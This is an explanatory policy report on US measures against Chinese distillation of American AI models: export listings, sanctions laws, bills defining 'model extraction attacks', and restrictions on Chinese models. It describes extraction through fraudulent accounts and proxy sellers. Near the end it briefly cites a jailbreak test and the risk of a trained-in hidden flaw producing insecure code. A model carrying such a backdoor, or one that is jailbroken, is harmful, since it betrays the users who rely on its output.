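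Megaspeed's entry lacks a footnote that BIS often uses to extend a listing to foreign-made items containing American technology. Chris McGuire, the former White House and State Department official, questioned whether the listing could stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips, most of which are made in Taiwan. BIS answered that its existing rules already cover advanced chips made abroad.

BIS is probably right about the chips, because it had kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for them four days earlier. Omitting the footnote could matter more for other foreign-made equipment. BIS would have good reason to include it if the goal were to cut DeepSeek off from as much hardware as possible.

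### Zhipu and other precedents

BIS has listed Chinese AI developers before. In 2019 it listed SenseTime and several other companies over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. In March 2025 it listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that develops large models. The closest precedent is Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, which BIS listed in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military through AI development.

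Zhipu has continued to release competitive models. In the September advisory, the agencies accused it of distilling GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released after BIS listed Zhipu. If the agencies are right, the listing did not stop Zhipu from distilling American models. This is unsurprising, because BIS does not treat API answers as a supply of controlled items.

Advocates of listing can fairly reply that BIS did not list Zhipu for distillation, so Zhipu had no reason to think it could get off the list by stopping distillation. A listing that BIS explicitly tied to distillation might have more influence, but it would also need a somewhat new justification. Just Security argues that the use of tens of thousands of false accounts fits the logic of Zhipu's listing, with more specific facts than in Zhipu's case. BIS could instead rely on the alleged military support to list DeepSeek, but it would have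 to depend more on distillation itself to list Moonshot.

### Subsidiaries

A listing normally binds only the companies BIS names, so a listed company can buy through a new subsidiary. Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company cited by Just Security, found that listed Chinese technology companies had set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends the restrictions on a listed company to any company it owns at least 50 percent of, directly or indirectly. Shares held by different listed companies are added together. If DeepSeek and Zhipu were both on the list and owned 30 and 20 percent of a joint venture, the rule would cover the venture.

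The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. Days before the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The rule will take effect again then unless BIS extends the suspension a second time or changes the regulations.

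Until then, BIS has to name subsidiaries individually, as it did in November with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's subsidiary in Malaysia. Even if the rule were in force, listing DeepSeek would not automatically restrict High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed it, because the rule covers companies that a listed company owns, not its backers.

### American users of the open models

If BIS listed Moonshot, a bank in Chicago could still download Kimi K3, run it on its own machines and adapt it. Its engineers might need a licence to email Moonshot a software fix privately, but a fix they posted for anyone to download would generally be outside the EAR. Prompts to Moonshot's own API might also need a licence if they contained unpublished technical information.

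Just Security therefore expects a listing to cause American companies little immediate disruption. Nearly 200 American start-ups had urged the government not to cut off Chinese open models, according to China's Commerce Ministry in China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). An Entity List designation alone would not cut off access to those models.

Blocking sanctions would be riskier for these users, because Americans may not deal in a blocked company's property. The users could argue that downloaded weights are exempt "informational materials". This argument is stronger for weights than for a chatbot's answers, because the file already exists. But users would still be relying on a copyright licence from a blocked company, which many corporate lawyers would probably advise against. The Treasury could remove the doubt by issuing a general licence, a standing permission that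 anyone may use.

### The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act

Congress passed a sanctions law for stolen trade secrets in 2022. According to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), the president must sanction foreign persons whom the president determines to have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. The theft must also have materially contributed to, or be reasonably likely to cause, a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability.

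Knowledge should be the easiest element to prove. Anthropic says it traced some of the traffic to people at both companies, and the false identities suggest that they knew Anthropic would refuse to serve them. Knowledge would be harder to prove against a company that bought a finished training dataset from a middleman.

Whether a trade secret exists is much more doubtful. Under federal law, the owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others don't know it. A developer's weights qualify easily, but a distiller never obtains them. The model's answers don't qualify as easily, because the developer sends them to any customer who pays. IAPS suggests that a model's capabilities, extracted through many answers, may together count as a trade secret, but concedes that this would be a novel interpretation.

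A better candidate is the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Anthropic could point to its encryption and its October safeguards as evidence that it tries to keep Claude's reasoning secret. The government's case would be strongest if it showed that Moonshot obtained hidden reasoning rather than finished answers.

Even then, the taking has to amount to theft. Federal trade-secret law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret, but expressly permits reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. Distillation through false accounts has features of both. The government would emphasise the false accounts, and Moonshot would say it had only studied a product's behaviour.

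The Act does not define "significant", which gives the president some latitude. The 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot would more easily count as significant than the 150,000 it attributed to DeepSeek. The agencies' broader charges in September would strengthen the case against both companies if the evidence is good.

The government could more easily argue the required threat for DeepSeek than for Moonshot. Just Security cites research by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, which found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. But the theft has to contribute to the threat. If the Chinese military wants the models mainly for abilities that DeepSeek developed on its own, the contracts are weak evidence that the theft contributed. For Moonshot, the government might argue that a nearly free rival built partly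 on Claude harms the economy, but lost sales at Anthropic would be poor evidence of a significant threat to U.S. economic health.

Distillation could therefore meet the test, but probably only on a generous reading of "trade secret". Such a reading might survive a court challenge, because the president makes the findings and courts usually defer to the executive on national security. A president who wants to avoid a confrontation can also decline to make the findings, and then has no duty to impose sanctions.

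### Five sanctions out of twelve

The president must impose at least five of twelve sanctions on any company he identifies under the Act. They include blocking its property, putting it on the Entity List, forbidding American banks to lend it more than $10 million, and banning foreign exchange transactions, banking transactions or American investment. Milder sanctions include denying it help from the US Export-Import Bank, opposing loans to it from international lenders, banning federal purchases from it and keeping its officers out of the country.

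The president could therefore sanction Moonshot quite lightly. The four milder measures and an Entity List designation would together meet the minimum without freezing any property. He has less choice with individuals, because he must block their property and they become ineligible for visas. The Act also covers people and companies that gave significant support to the theft, which IAPS thinks could include sellers of proxy access.

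The State Department first used the Act on 24 February 2026, more than three years after it took effect, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). It sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian broker of hacking tools, along with its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), an employee of an American defence contractor had stolen eight exploits, which are techniques for attacking software flaws that have no fix yet. He pleaded guilty to selling them and was sentenced to more than seven years.

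This case was far simpler than a distillation case would be. The employee took eight identifiable secrets from a company that had sold them only to the US government and selected allies, and he had confessed in court. The Treasury also blocked Operation Zero on the same day under an existing order on cyberattacks, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*. The case therefore gives little guidance on how broadly the Act applies, or on how the government would use it on its own.

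### A new emergency order

Just Security proposes that the president declare a national emergency under IEEPA over the foreign misappropriation of American AI capabilities. The order could target large-scale extraction through false accounts, and the Treasury would not have to show that anyone had stolen a trade secret.

The existing cyber order may already allow sanctions on distillers, since it covers some misappropriation by digital means for commercial advantage. But it allows only full blocking. A new order could include intermediate measures, such as barring American cloud companies from supplying listed developers with computing power for training. That ban would cover chips rented inside the United States, which the November rule probably does not.

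The Treasury could also block individual engineers and the people who sell proxy access. This might have little effect on an engineer in Beijing who has no American bank account and no plans to travel. It would do more harm to a proxy seller who needs to pay American AI companies every day, although a replacement could open fairly quickly.

### Escalation in stages

Just Security recommends using these powers on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in three stages, with clear conditions for easing the pressure at each one.

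| Stage | Main measures | Who else would be affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entity List designation, with licences presumptively refused | Suppliers of chips, equipment and software |
| 2 | Emergency order, ban on American computing power for training, sanctions on individuals and proxy sellers, military-company designations | American cloud companies and investors |
| 3 | Full blocking sanctions on the developers, and on foreign companies that support them | Foreign cloud companies and users of the developers' services |

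Two further lists designate military companies. The Treasury's list restricts American investment in them, and the Pentagon's, known as the Section 1260H list, restricts military purchasing from them. Either designation could also damage a developer's reputation with investors, universities and customers in other countries.

The argument for escalating in stages is that a distiller now risks little more than losing its accounts, while immediate blocking sanctions would use up most of Washington's leverage. A company facing stage 1 would still have a reason to stop, because harsher measures could follow. The government would also have time to assemble evidence that could withstand scrutiny, which it needs if it wants other countries to cooperate.

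Stage 1 is weak, however, because these companies already do without most of what a listing would deny them. They could use the time before stage 2 to move money, create subsidiaries and find other suppliers. Verifying that a company had stopped would also be difficult. Anthropic can monitor its own traffic, but the hidden accounts are meant to avoid detection. A promise to remove a company that reforms is also less credible because every department on the committee has to agree.

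None of these stages can undo the distillation that has already happened. Moonshot has published K3's weights, and people who have downloaded them can keep using them whatever happens to the company. Sanctions make more sense as a deterrent to the next campaign, and a quick, limited penalty may deter better than a severe one that the government keeps postponing.

### China's countermeasures

China's Commerce Ministry warned on 27 July that it would take "all necessary measures", which it did not specify, if the United States acted on the distillation charges. American AI developers sell little in China, so retaliation would probably hit other industries. Manufacturers that depend on Chinese minerals could suffer much of the harm, although Anthropic and OpenAI would get most of the benefit from deterring distillers.

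China had shown one form of retaliation on 22 June, when it banned exports of dual-use items to ten American companies, including the drone maker Red Cat and the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). The ban also forbids people in other countries from passing Chinese dual-use items on to these companies.

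The ministry said it imposed these controls because the Pentagon had added more Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, to its list of military companies on 8 June. Distillation did not prompt the controls. On the same day as the export ban, China's Finance Ministry barred government purchases of products from another 46 American entities.

Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* points out that China's response concentrated on defence companies, which already did very little business with China, and on American rare earth producers. The law firm thinks this may mean Beijing wanted to avoid a serious escalation.

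China could do much more damage by restricting minerals. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in products such as semiconductors and infrared equipment. It suspended the ban in November 2025 under the truce. Just Security warns that the United States has no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths and little buffer against a long interruption in supply. This danger explains much of the administration's caution better than any doubt about distillation does.

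Recent events suggest that a listing alone might not provoke such a severe response. On 24 November China extended its suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027, as People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports. The extension came five days after the American control on rented chips took effect and a day after BIS listed Megaspeed. Beijing had threatened countermeasures over the chip rule but left this part of the truce in place.

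Unlike those measures, though, a listing for DeepSeek or Moonshot would name a leading Chinese developer. The truce also now runs for only short periods at a time. Earlier in November, China extended its suspension of export controls on 16 other American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), while BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule. If BIS published DeepSeek's listing in December, both governments would have to decide within weeks whether to renew these suspensions.

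## Bills in Congress against distillation

Officials can already put a distiller on the Entity List or freeze its assets, but they can postpone the decision, as they have with DeepSeek. In 2026 members of Congress introduced two bills that would set deadlines for that decision. Other bills and amendments would instead help American developers protect their models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, has advanced the furthest of these bills. Press accounts use more than one title for it. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April with John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The same day, the committee unanimously approved H.R. 8169, which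 would speed up decisions on Entity List proposals.

### What counts as an attack

H.R. 8283 would not make distillation a crime. It would define a "model extraction attack" and expose foreigners who carry one out to listing and sanctions. An attack is the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model", by querying that does at least one of the following:

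- gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits
- uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- breaks terms that specifically forbid using the model's answers to build or improve another model

The government could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of queries, their concentration on particular skills, coordination between accounts, or timing that fits another model's development. Anthropic published similar kinds of evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February.

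The definition excludes training that the provider's terms or the model's owner permit, so it does not cover paying customers who distill within those terms. The model must also be closed and have an American owner. OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, which appeared in the September advisory's charges against Moonshot, would not count because its weights are open.

The bill also covers "fraudulent account network providers", foreigners who knowingly supply accounts that let people in restricted countries use a closed American model. A seller in Shenzhen could qualify by selling a Claude account to a student, even if nobody used it for distillation. Services that only disguise a user's location for the sake of free expression are exempt. The government would look for these providers only among "entities of concern", mostly people and companies located in China or Russia or directed by companies there. It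 would therefore seem to miss an independent seller in Bangkok who supplies the same accounts.

### From finding to sanction

Huizenga first proposed that the State Department identify offenders. His *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026), which the committee adopted, moved that job to the Commerce Department, along with responsibility for the public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those who had conducted or directed attacks in the past year.

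On 5 August, two Republican and two Democratic senators, Bill Hagerty, Tim Scott, Andy Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto, introduced a companion bill, S. 5252. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, has almost the same definition but much stricter consequences.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying offenders | Commerce, within 180 days of enactment | Commerce, through the head of BIS, within 180 days |
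| Entity List | The End-User Review Committee must vote within 210 days, but only on attacks after the assessment | BIS must add every company identified, and subsidiaries it owns at least 50 percent of, within 210 days |
| Blocking sanctions | The president may impose them | The president must impose them |
| How the president can decline | By not acting | By certifying to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest, and explaining why |

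If Commerce takes the full 180 days to complete its assessment, the first vote under the House bill has to cover only attacks in the 30 days that follow. The campaigns that Anthropic and the government have described so far would not require a vote unless they continued. This may be meant to give distillers a chance to stop, but a company could also just pause for a month. The president could still block the company's property for the earlier attacks.

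The president can already block property under IEEPA after declaring a national emergency, so the House bill does little to expand that power. It mainly adds deadlines, a public list and reports to Congress. Neither bill waives the requirement to declare an emergency, though sanctions laws often do.

The Senate bill would change much more. Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, is among the six that the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused in September. If Commerce agreed with the agencies, the president would have to block Alibaba's property or sign a waiver. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026) says the bill would "authorize" sanctions, which understates its effect.

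Both bills would still let Commerce find that no company has carried out attacks, because it decides "which, if any" have. Under the Senate bill, BIS would make that decision, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, had reportedly been trying to avoid listing Chinese companies. Kessler could find the evidence insufficient, though this would be awkward after three other agencies had named companies.

In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the House bill to affect "very few additional people and entities". It estimates that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031, including the cost of the equivalent of five full-time employees. That seems a small staff for identifying who is behind campaigns that can involve thousands of fake accounts, although other agencies would contribute.

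### Three invented cases

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou opens 5,000 Claude accounts under false names and trains its next model on the answers. This is plainly an attack. Under the House bill, Commerce should name the laboratory publicly, and the president could then freeze its American assets. Under the Senate bill, the president would have to freeze them, without a waiver, and BIS would have to put the laboratory on the Entity List. Using the accounts only to write a shopping app would not be an attack, despite the false names, because it wouldn't improve another AI model.

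Suppose a start-up in Paris buys access to an American model under its own name and trains a rival chatbot on the answers, which the provider's terms specifically forbid. This would count as an extraction attack even though the start-up hid nothing, because breaking the terms is enough. The start-up would also be an "entity of concern", which includes any foreigner, wherever they are, who is conducting or attempting such an attack. The House bill would therefore let the president freeze a French company's assets over a breach of contract. The president would presumably choose not to, but under the Senate bill sparing the company would require a waiver, unless Commerce left it out of its findings. The start-up might also fall outside the definition if it stopped before the assessment, because this part of the definition is in the present tense.

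Neither bill has an exception for research, small models or work given away for free, so a university group that trains a small model on a closed model's answers, against the provider's terms, and publishes it would get no special treatment. A group at Berkeley would be safe because the bills are aimed at foreigners. The Senate bill counts anyone located in the United States as a US person, which protects the group's foreign students, but the House bill doesn't define the term. A group in Toronto would be in the same position as the Paris start-up and could be put on a government list of attackers. It could avoid this by distilling Kimi K3, whose weights are public and whose owner is Chinese, even if K3 had been trained on Claude's answers.

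### Narrowing the definition

Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports H.R. 8283 but objects to basing sanctions on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between providers and change often. The article, from the technology policy think tank Center for Data Innovation, proposes defining an attack as intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That definition would still cover the Hangzhou laboratory but not the groups in Paris and Toronto.

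Subsidiaries of some Chinese companies buy access from OpenAI openly. Maldonado's narrower definition would not cover a subsidiary that distilled under its own name, because it would have committed no account fraud. Congress could instead keep the terms-of-service test for companies from China and Russia and require fraud for everyone else.

Maldonado also wants a public summary of the evidence against each company on the attackers list, because the government would probably depend on what AI companies tell it. This seems right, since neither bill sets a standard of proof or gives a company a way to contest its listing. A summary would let outsiders catch mistakes like the impossible dates in the September advisory.

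The article also proposes safe harbours for open-source development, academic research and security testing. These would partly address Nathan Lambert's worry that the phrase "distillation attack" could give a bad name to a technique that universities need. The House bill's term "model extraction attack" has the same problem.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group linked to the think tank FDD, endorsed H.R. 8283 on 30 June. It argues that China gets around the chip controls by distilling American models "instead of training its own", and that the bill closes this loophole. This is overstated, since a distiller still needs chips to train a competitive model, though distillation can help it get more out of them.

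### Helping the developer

The Center for Data Innovation doubts that penalties will do much against state-approved campaigns if companies treat the penalties as a cost of doing business. It also points out that existing law gives the government and targeted companies no systematic way to share intelligence. H.R. 8283 would create a voluntary, confidential channel for developers to share information with the Commerce Department and require a public report on best practices, but several other proposals focus on defence.

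The AI Cyber Defense Act would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, sponsor it in the House. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. The bill would also create a roundtable of government and industry to develop standards for using AI in cyber defence.

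Harrigan told Johnson that rivals can "distill and steal" for 5 to 10 percent of what American companies spend. That figure is hard to assess because nobody outside the rival companies knows how much distillation saves them.

An advantage of guidance is that a developer can block suspicious queries without proving who sent them, whereas the government has to identify a company before punishing it. A mistake also does less damage, because losing an account is less serious than having assets frozen. But the standards would be voluntary, so a provider could ignore them and keep selling to distillers. The standards would most help smaller providers that want to stop distillation but don't know how.

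Antitrust law is another obstacle because it makes competitors wary of sharing warnings. On 13 July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an exemption as an amendment to the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets military policy. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) includes "systematic querying" designed to distill a model. Representative Bob Latta offered a similar exemption for the House version in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. On 23 July, Schiff, Banks, Latta and Representative Whitesides introduced the idea as a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026).

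Under the Senate amendment, OpenAI could warn Anthropic about a suspicious group of accounts if it did so in good faith and only for security. If someone sued, OpenAI would have to prove both. The exemption doesn't permit boycotts, so the two companies could share the warning but might still be at risk if they agreed to refuse the same customer. This gives a wrongly flagged start-up some protection, but no way to appeal.

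The exemption may also be a poor fit for commercial distillers. It covers unauthorised access that benefits a hostile government or a company such a government owns, controls or directs, as well as access that creates a substantial risk of, for example, a cyberweapon. Moonshot is a private company, and the September advisory alleged only that Beijing was likely aware of the distillation, so a cautious lawyer at OpenAI might not be sure that a warning about Moonshot qualified. The amendment also doesn't change the Stored Communications Act, the other law that makes companies cautious.

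Another part of the amendment would let competitors agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI systems for security reasons, after notifying the attorney general. That is a much bigger change than letting them share lists of suspicious accounts, and some members who would support the rest of the amendment could vote against it as a result.

The House defence bill already has a more modest provision, Section 1706, which would extend the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, including its antitrust exemption, through 2035. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) calls including the extension critical because the law is due to expire in December 2026. The extension would not settle whether the exemption covers warnings about distillers.

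### What can pass by January

The full House does not appear to have voted on H.R. 8283. The Senate bill went to the Banking Committee, whose chairman, Scott, is one of the bill's sponsors. Either bill could still become law, but the two chambers would first have to agree on whether sanctions are optional, and as of early December they have about four weeks left. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The unanimous committee vote and the sponsors from both parties suggest that reintroduced bills would find support.

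The defence bill is a faster route because Congress passes one every year. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators could add the antitrust exemption or the sanctions to the final text, but they may not. Even if the president signed H.R. 8283 on 1 January, Commerce would have until 30 June to name its first distiller.

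## Restrictions on Chinese AI models in the United States

The bills against distillation would punish companies that copied American models. Other measures restrict the use of Chinese models inside the United States, even when nobody has accused the developer of copying. As of early December 2026, these measures mostly apply to government devices and purchases, and private American companies can still use almost any Chinese model.

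People support restrictions for several reasons. Two House committees opened an inquiry in April 2026 over data security, censorship and alleged distillation, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Many officials also worry that cheap Chinese models will make American companies dependent on them. A measure that deals well with one of these problems may do nothing about the others.

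### Government devices

Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed within two weeks. At least a dozen states now have such a ban. The exact total depends on whether one counts governors' orders and the policies of state technology offices as well as statutes. In early 2025 the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also told their staff not to use DeepSeek.

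These bans are about data security, which would be a concern even if DeepSeek had never distilled another model. DeepSeek's app sends users' prompts to servers in China, where the authorities can demand data from companies. A technology office can deal with this by blocking the app and the website on the devices it manages.

Blocking Chinese AI apps on employees' phones has little effect on models that run unseen within websites or other software. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that a federal website used an Alibaba model to let the public search proposed regulations.

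### Downloaded weights

Suppose a start-up in Denver builds contract-review software on Moonshot's Kimi K3. It downloads the model's weights, fine-tunes them on thousands of old contracts, runs the result on rented servers in Virginia and sells it under its own brand. Its customers' contracts never go to China. The weights cannot send data anywhere by themselves, although the start-up could create a risk by connecting the model to the internet and letting it act on its own.

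The start-up can also copy the file, rename it and pass it to other companies. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) says this could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is true of small models and determined users, but a company with customers and investors is easier to deter because it would risk its business to save money on software.

Some concerns remain even if the model runs in Virginia. Its answers may suit Chinese censors, and its safeguards may be weaker. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) cites a jailbreak test in which a DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Weak safeguards matter much less for a tool that only reads contracts than for a public chatbot. A developer could also have trained in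 a hidden flaw that ordinary testing might miss, such as a tendency to write insecure code in certain circumstances.

### How widely American companies use Chinese models

Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Airbnb now says its AI runs "overwhelmingly" on American models and it uses a limited number of Chinese ones through American providers. DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. Thomson Reuters uses a heavily retrained version of Qwen on its own infrastructure.

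The three most used models on OpenRouter in October, measured by tokens, were all Chinese. But OpenRouter does not represent the whole American market well. Its customers are mostly developers who compare models and prices, not all of them are American, and large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. On the other hand, its figures exclude models that companies run on their own servers.

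In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported, after an inquiry, that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the economy and that much of this use was hard to track. They compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment.

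The comparison with Huawei works well for dependence but less well for control. A carrier that bought Huawei's equipment often needed Huawei for updates and repairs, while the Denver start-up could keep using its copy of Kimi if Moonshot disappeared. The start-up would depend on Moonshot mainly for the next version.

### Federal purchases

Congress has enacted two bans, both in the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2026. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, reproduces the broader one. That ban requires the Pentagon to remove all AI developed by DeepSeek, its backer High-Flyer, or any company that High-Flyer funds, supports or has at least a 20 percent stake in. Contractors may not use this AI in their work for the Pentagon. The defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research, testing and counterterrorism.

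This ban covers weights as well as apps. The other provision, archived in AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, applies to the "DeepSeek application" and successor applications or services on intelligence agencies' national security systems. An agency that ran DeepSeek's weights in its own software could argue that it was not using the application.

For other Chinese developers, section 1532 only required the secretary to consider issuing guidance. If he issues it, contractors must follow it too. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* both describe the ban as already covering AI from any Chinese company, which is broader than the section's text. A cautious contractor may follow the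 broader reading anyway. Freshfields expects contractors to have to certify that they comply, and a false certification could expose them to a fraud claim by the government.

Several bills would go further. Members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025 to stop executive agencies from using or buying Chinese models, according to ThePrint's *US lawmakers propose to introduce ‘No Adversarial AI Act’*. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, would identify the AI systems to exclude, SecurityWeek reports.

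Zhou describes two newer proposals. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require the Pentagon to ban models from a group of Chinese developers and "derivative models" substantially derived from those models through fine-tuning, distillation or similar methods. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would apply to the whole federal government and to software that relies on a banned model.

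| Measure | Status | Effect on the Denver start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1532, fiscal 2026 | Law | Can sell to the Pentagon unless the secretary issues guidance covering Moonshot |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Bill | Could lose federal customers if the council lists Kimi |
| Section 1651, fiscal 2027 | Part of a Senate bill | Would lose the Pentagon, because its model is a derivative of Kimi |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bill | Would lose nearly all federal customers |

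These measures would not affect the start-up's private customers, but the company may not want to maintain a separate product for the government. Much larger companies could face the same problem. SpaceX, a major Pentagon contractor, has bought Anysphere, which built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi.

Under Section 1651, an American model trained largely on Kimi's answers could also be a banned derivative, even though Moonshot might have used Claude's output to train Kimi to give some of those answers. Because developers often mix data from many models, the ban's reach would depend heavily on how "substantially" is interpreted.

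In mid-November, when Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, the former congressman Tiahrt (2026) urged lawmakers in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to pass it without measures that would harm the chip industry.

### The Commerce Department's supply-chain rules

A procurement ban cannot stop a bank from using Qwen, but the Commerce Department has a power that might. In May 2019 President Trump declared an emergency under IEEPA over foreign adversaries' role in American information and communications technology and services (ICTS). The department's ICTS rules let it prohibit a private transaction that meets four conditions:

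- Someone in the United States acquires, imports, installs or uses the technology, or otherwise deals in it.
- A foreign country or national has an interest in the transaction or the technology.
- The company that designed, developed, made or supplied the technology is under a foreign adversary's ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction. China and Russia are both on the list of adversaries.
- The transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage or of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or an unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety.

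The department first used this power to ban a company's products in June 2024, when it prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans. Antivirus software has extensive access to a computer and receives constant updates, so the department feared that the Russian government could use it to steal data or install malicious code. New sales had to stop in July and updates in September. The ban also barred other companies from building Kaspersky's software into their own products. People who already had the software could lawfully keep using it, but it became much less useful without updates.

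In January 2025 the department used the same power against a whole class of products. It banned connected vehicles with certain Chinese or Russian software starting with model year 2027, and those with certain hardware from either country starting with model year 2030. Carmakers must file declarations that they comply. The department took about ten months from its first public notice to the final rule, which is quick for a regulation but slow compared with the release of new AI models.

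A similar rule could cover Kimi. Downloading, hosting and using the model are all transactions, and Moonshot is under Chinese jurisdiction. Moonshot also keeps rights in the weights and licenses them to users, which probably gives it the necessary interest. Proving the risk would be harder. The department could point to weak safeguards or possible hidden flaws, but a model on an isolated American server needs no updates and sends no data to China. A rule limited to power grids, hospitals and other sensitive uses would be easier to justify than one covering the Denver start-up.

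The department would also have to decide when a modified model stops counting as Chinese. The vehicle rule exempts open-source software unless a company has modified it for proprietary purposes and kept the changes to itself. If the department copied that exemption for AI, the start-up might be allowed to use Kimi as Moonshot released it but not its own fine-tuned version, even though the fine-tuned version is probably safer for its customers.

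Enforcement would depend on records of where models come from. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an "AI bill of materials" among the House committees' twelve recommendations. The Denver start-up could write one easily. A hospital that buys the start-up's product through a reseller may not know what it contains, so the document could be useful even without a ban.

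### Free speech and informational materials

The government has wide freedom to choose what it buys. In 2018 a federal appeals court rejected Kaspersky's claim that Congress had unconstitutionally punished it by banning its products from federal systems. A ban on private use of a Chinese model would raise harder legal questions.

The First Amendment protects Americans' right to receive material from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument for protecting model weights is weaker, because nobody can read them the way programmers read source code, but researchers publish and study them, and people use them to produce text.

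Whether a ban survived in court would depend heavily on the government's reason for it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market. The Court relied on the data TikTok collected from about 170 million American users. This reasoning would fit a ban on DeepSeek's app, but not a ban on model weights that run on American servers and send no data to China. A ban based on Chinese models' answers about Taiwan would be the hardest to defend, because the government would be suppressing a source for its views. Courts would probably apply a less demanding test to a ban based on distillation, because that reason is unrelated to the views in a model's output.

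The ICTS rules face an additional limit because they rest on IEEPA, which exempts "informational materials" from both direct and indirect restrictions. In 2020 two federal judges blocked the Commerce Department's first restrictions on TikTok after finding that the restrictions probably violated this exemption. If users of Kimi relied on the exemption, the government would reply that model weights are working software, more like an antivirus program than a film or a book. No court appears to have decided whether the exemption covers AI models.

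Congress could avoid the IEEPA limit by passing a separate statute, which would have to satisfy only the Constitution. Supporters of a broad ban on weights therefore have a good reason to seek a new law instead of relying on the department's existing rules.

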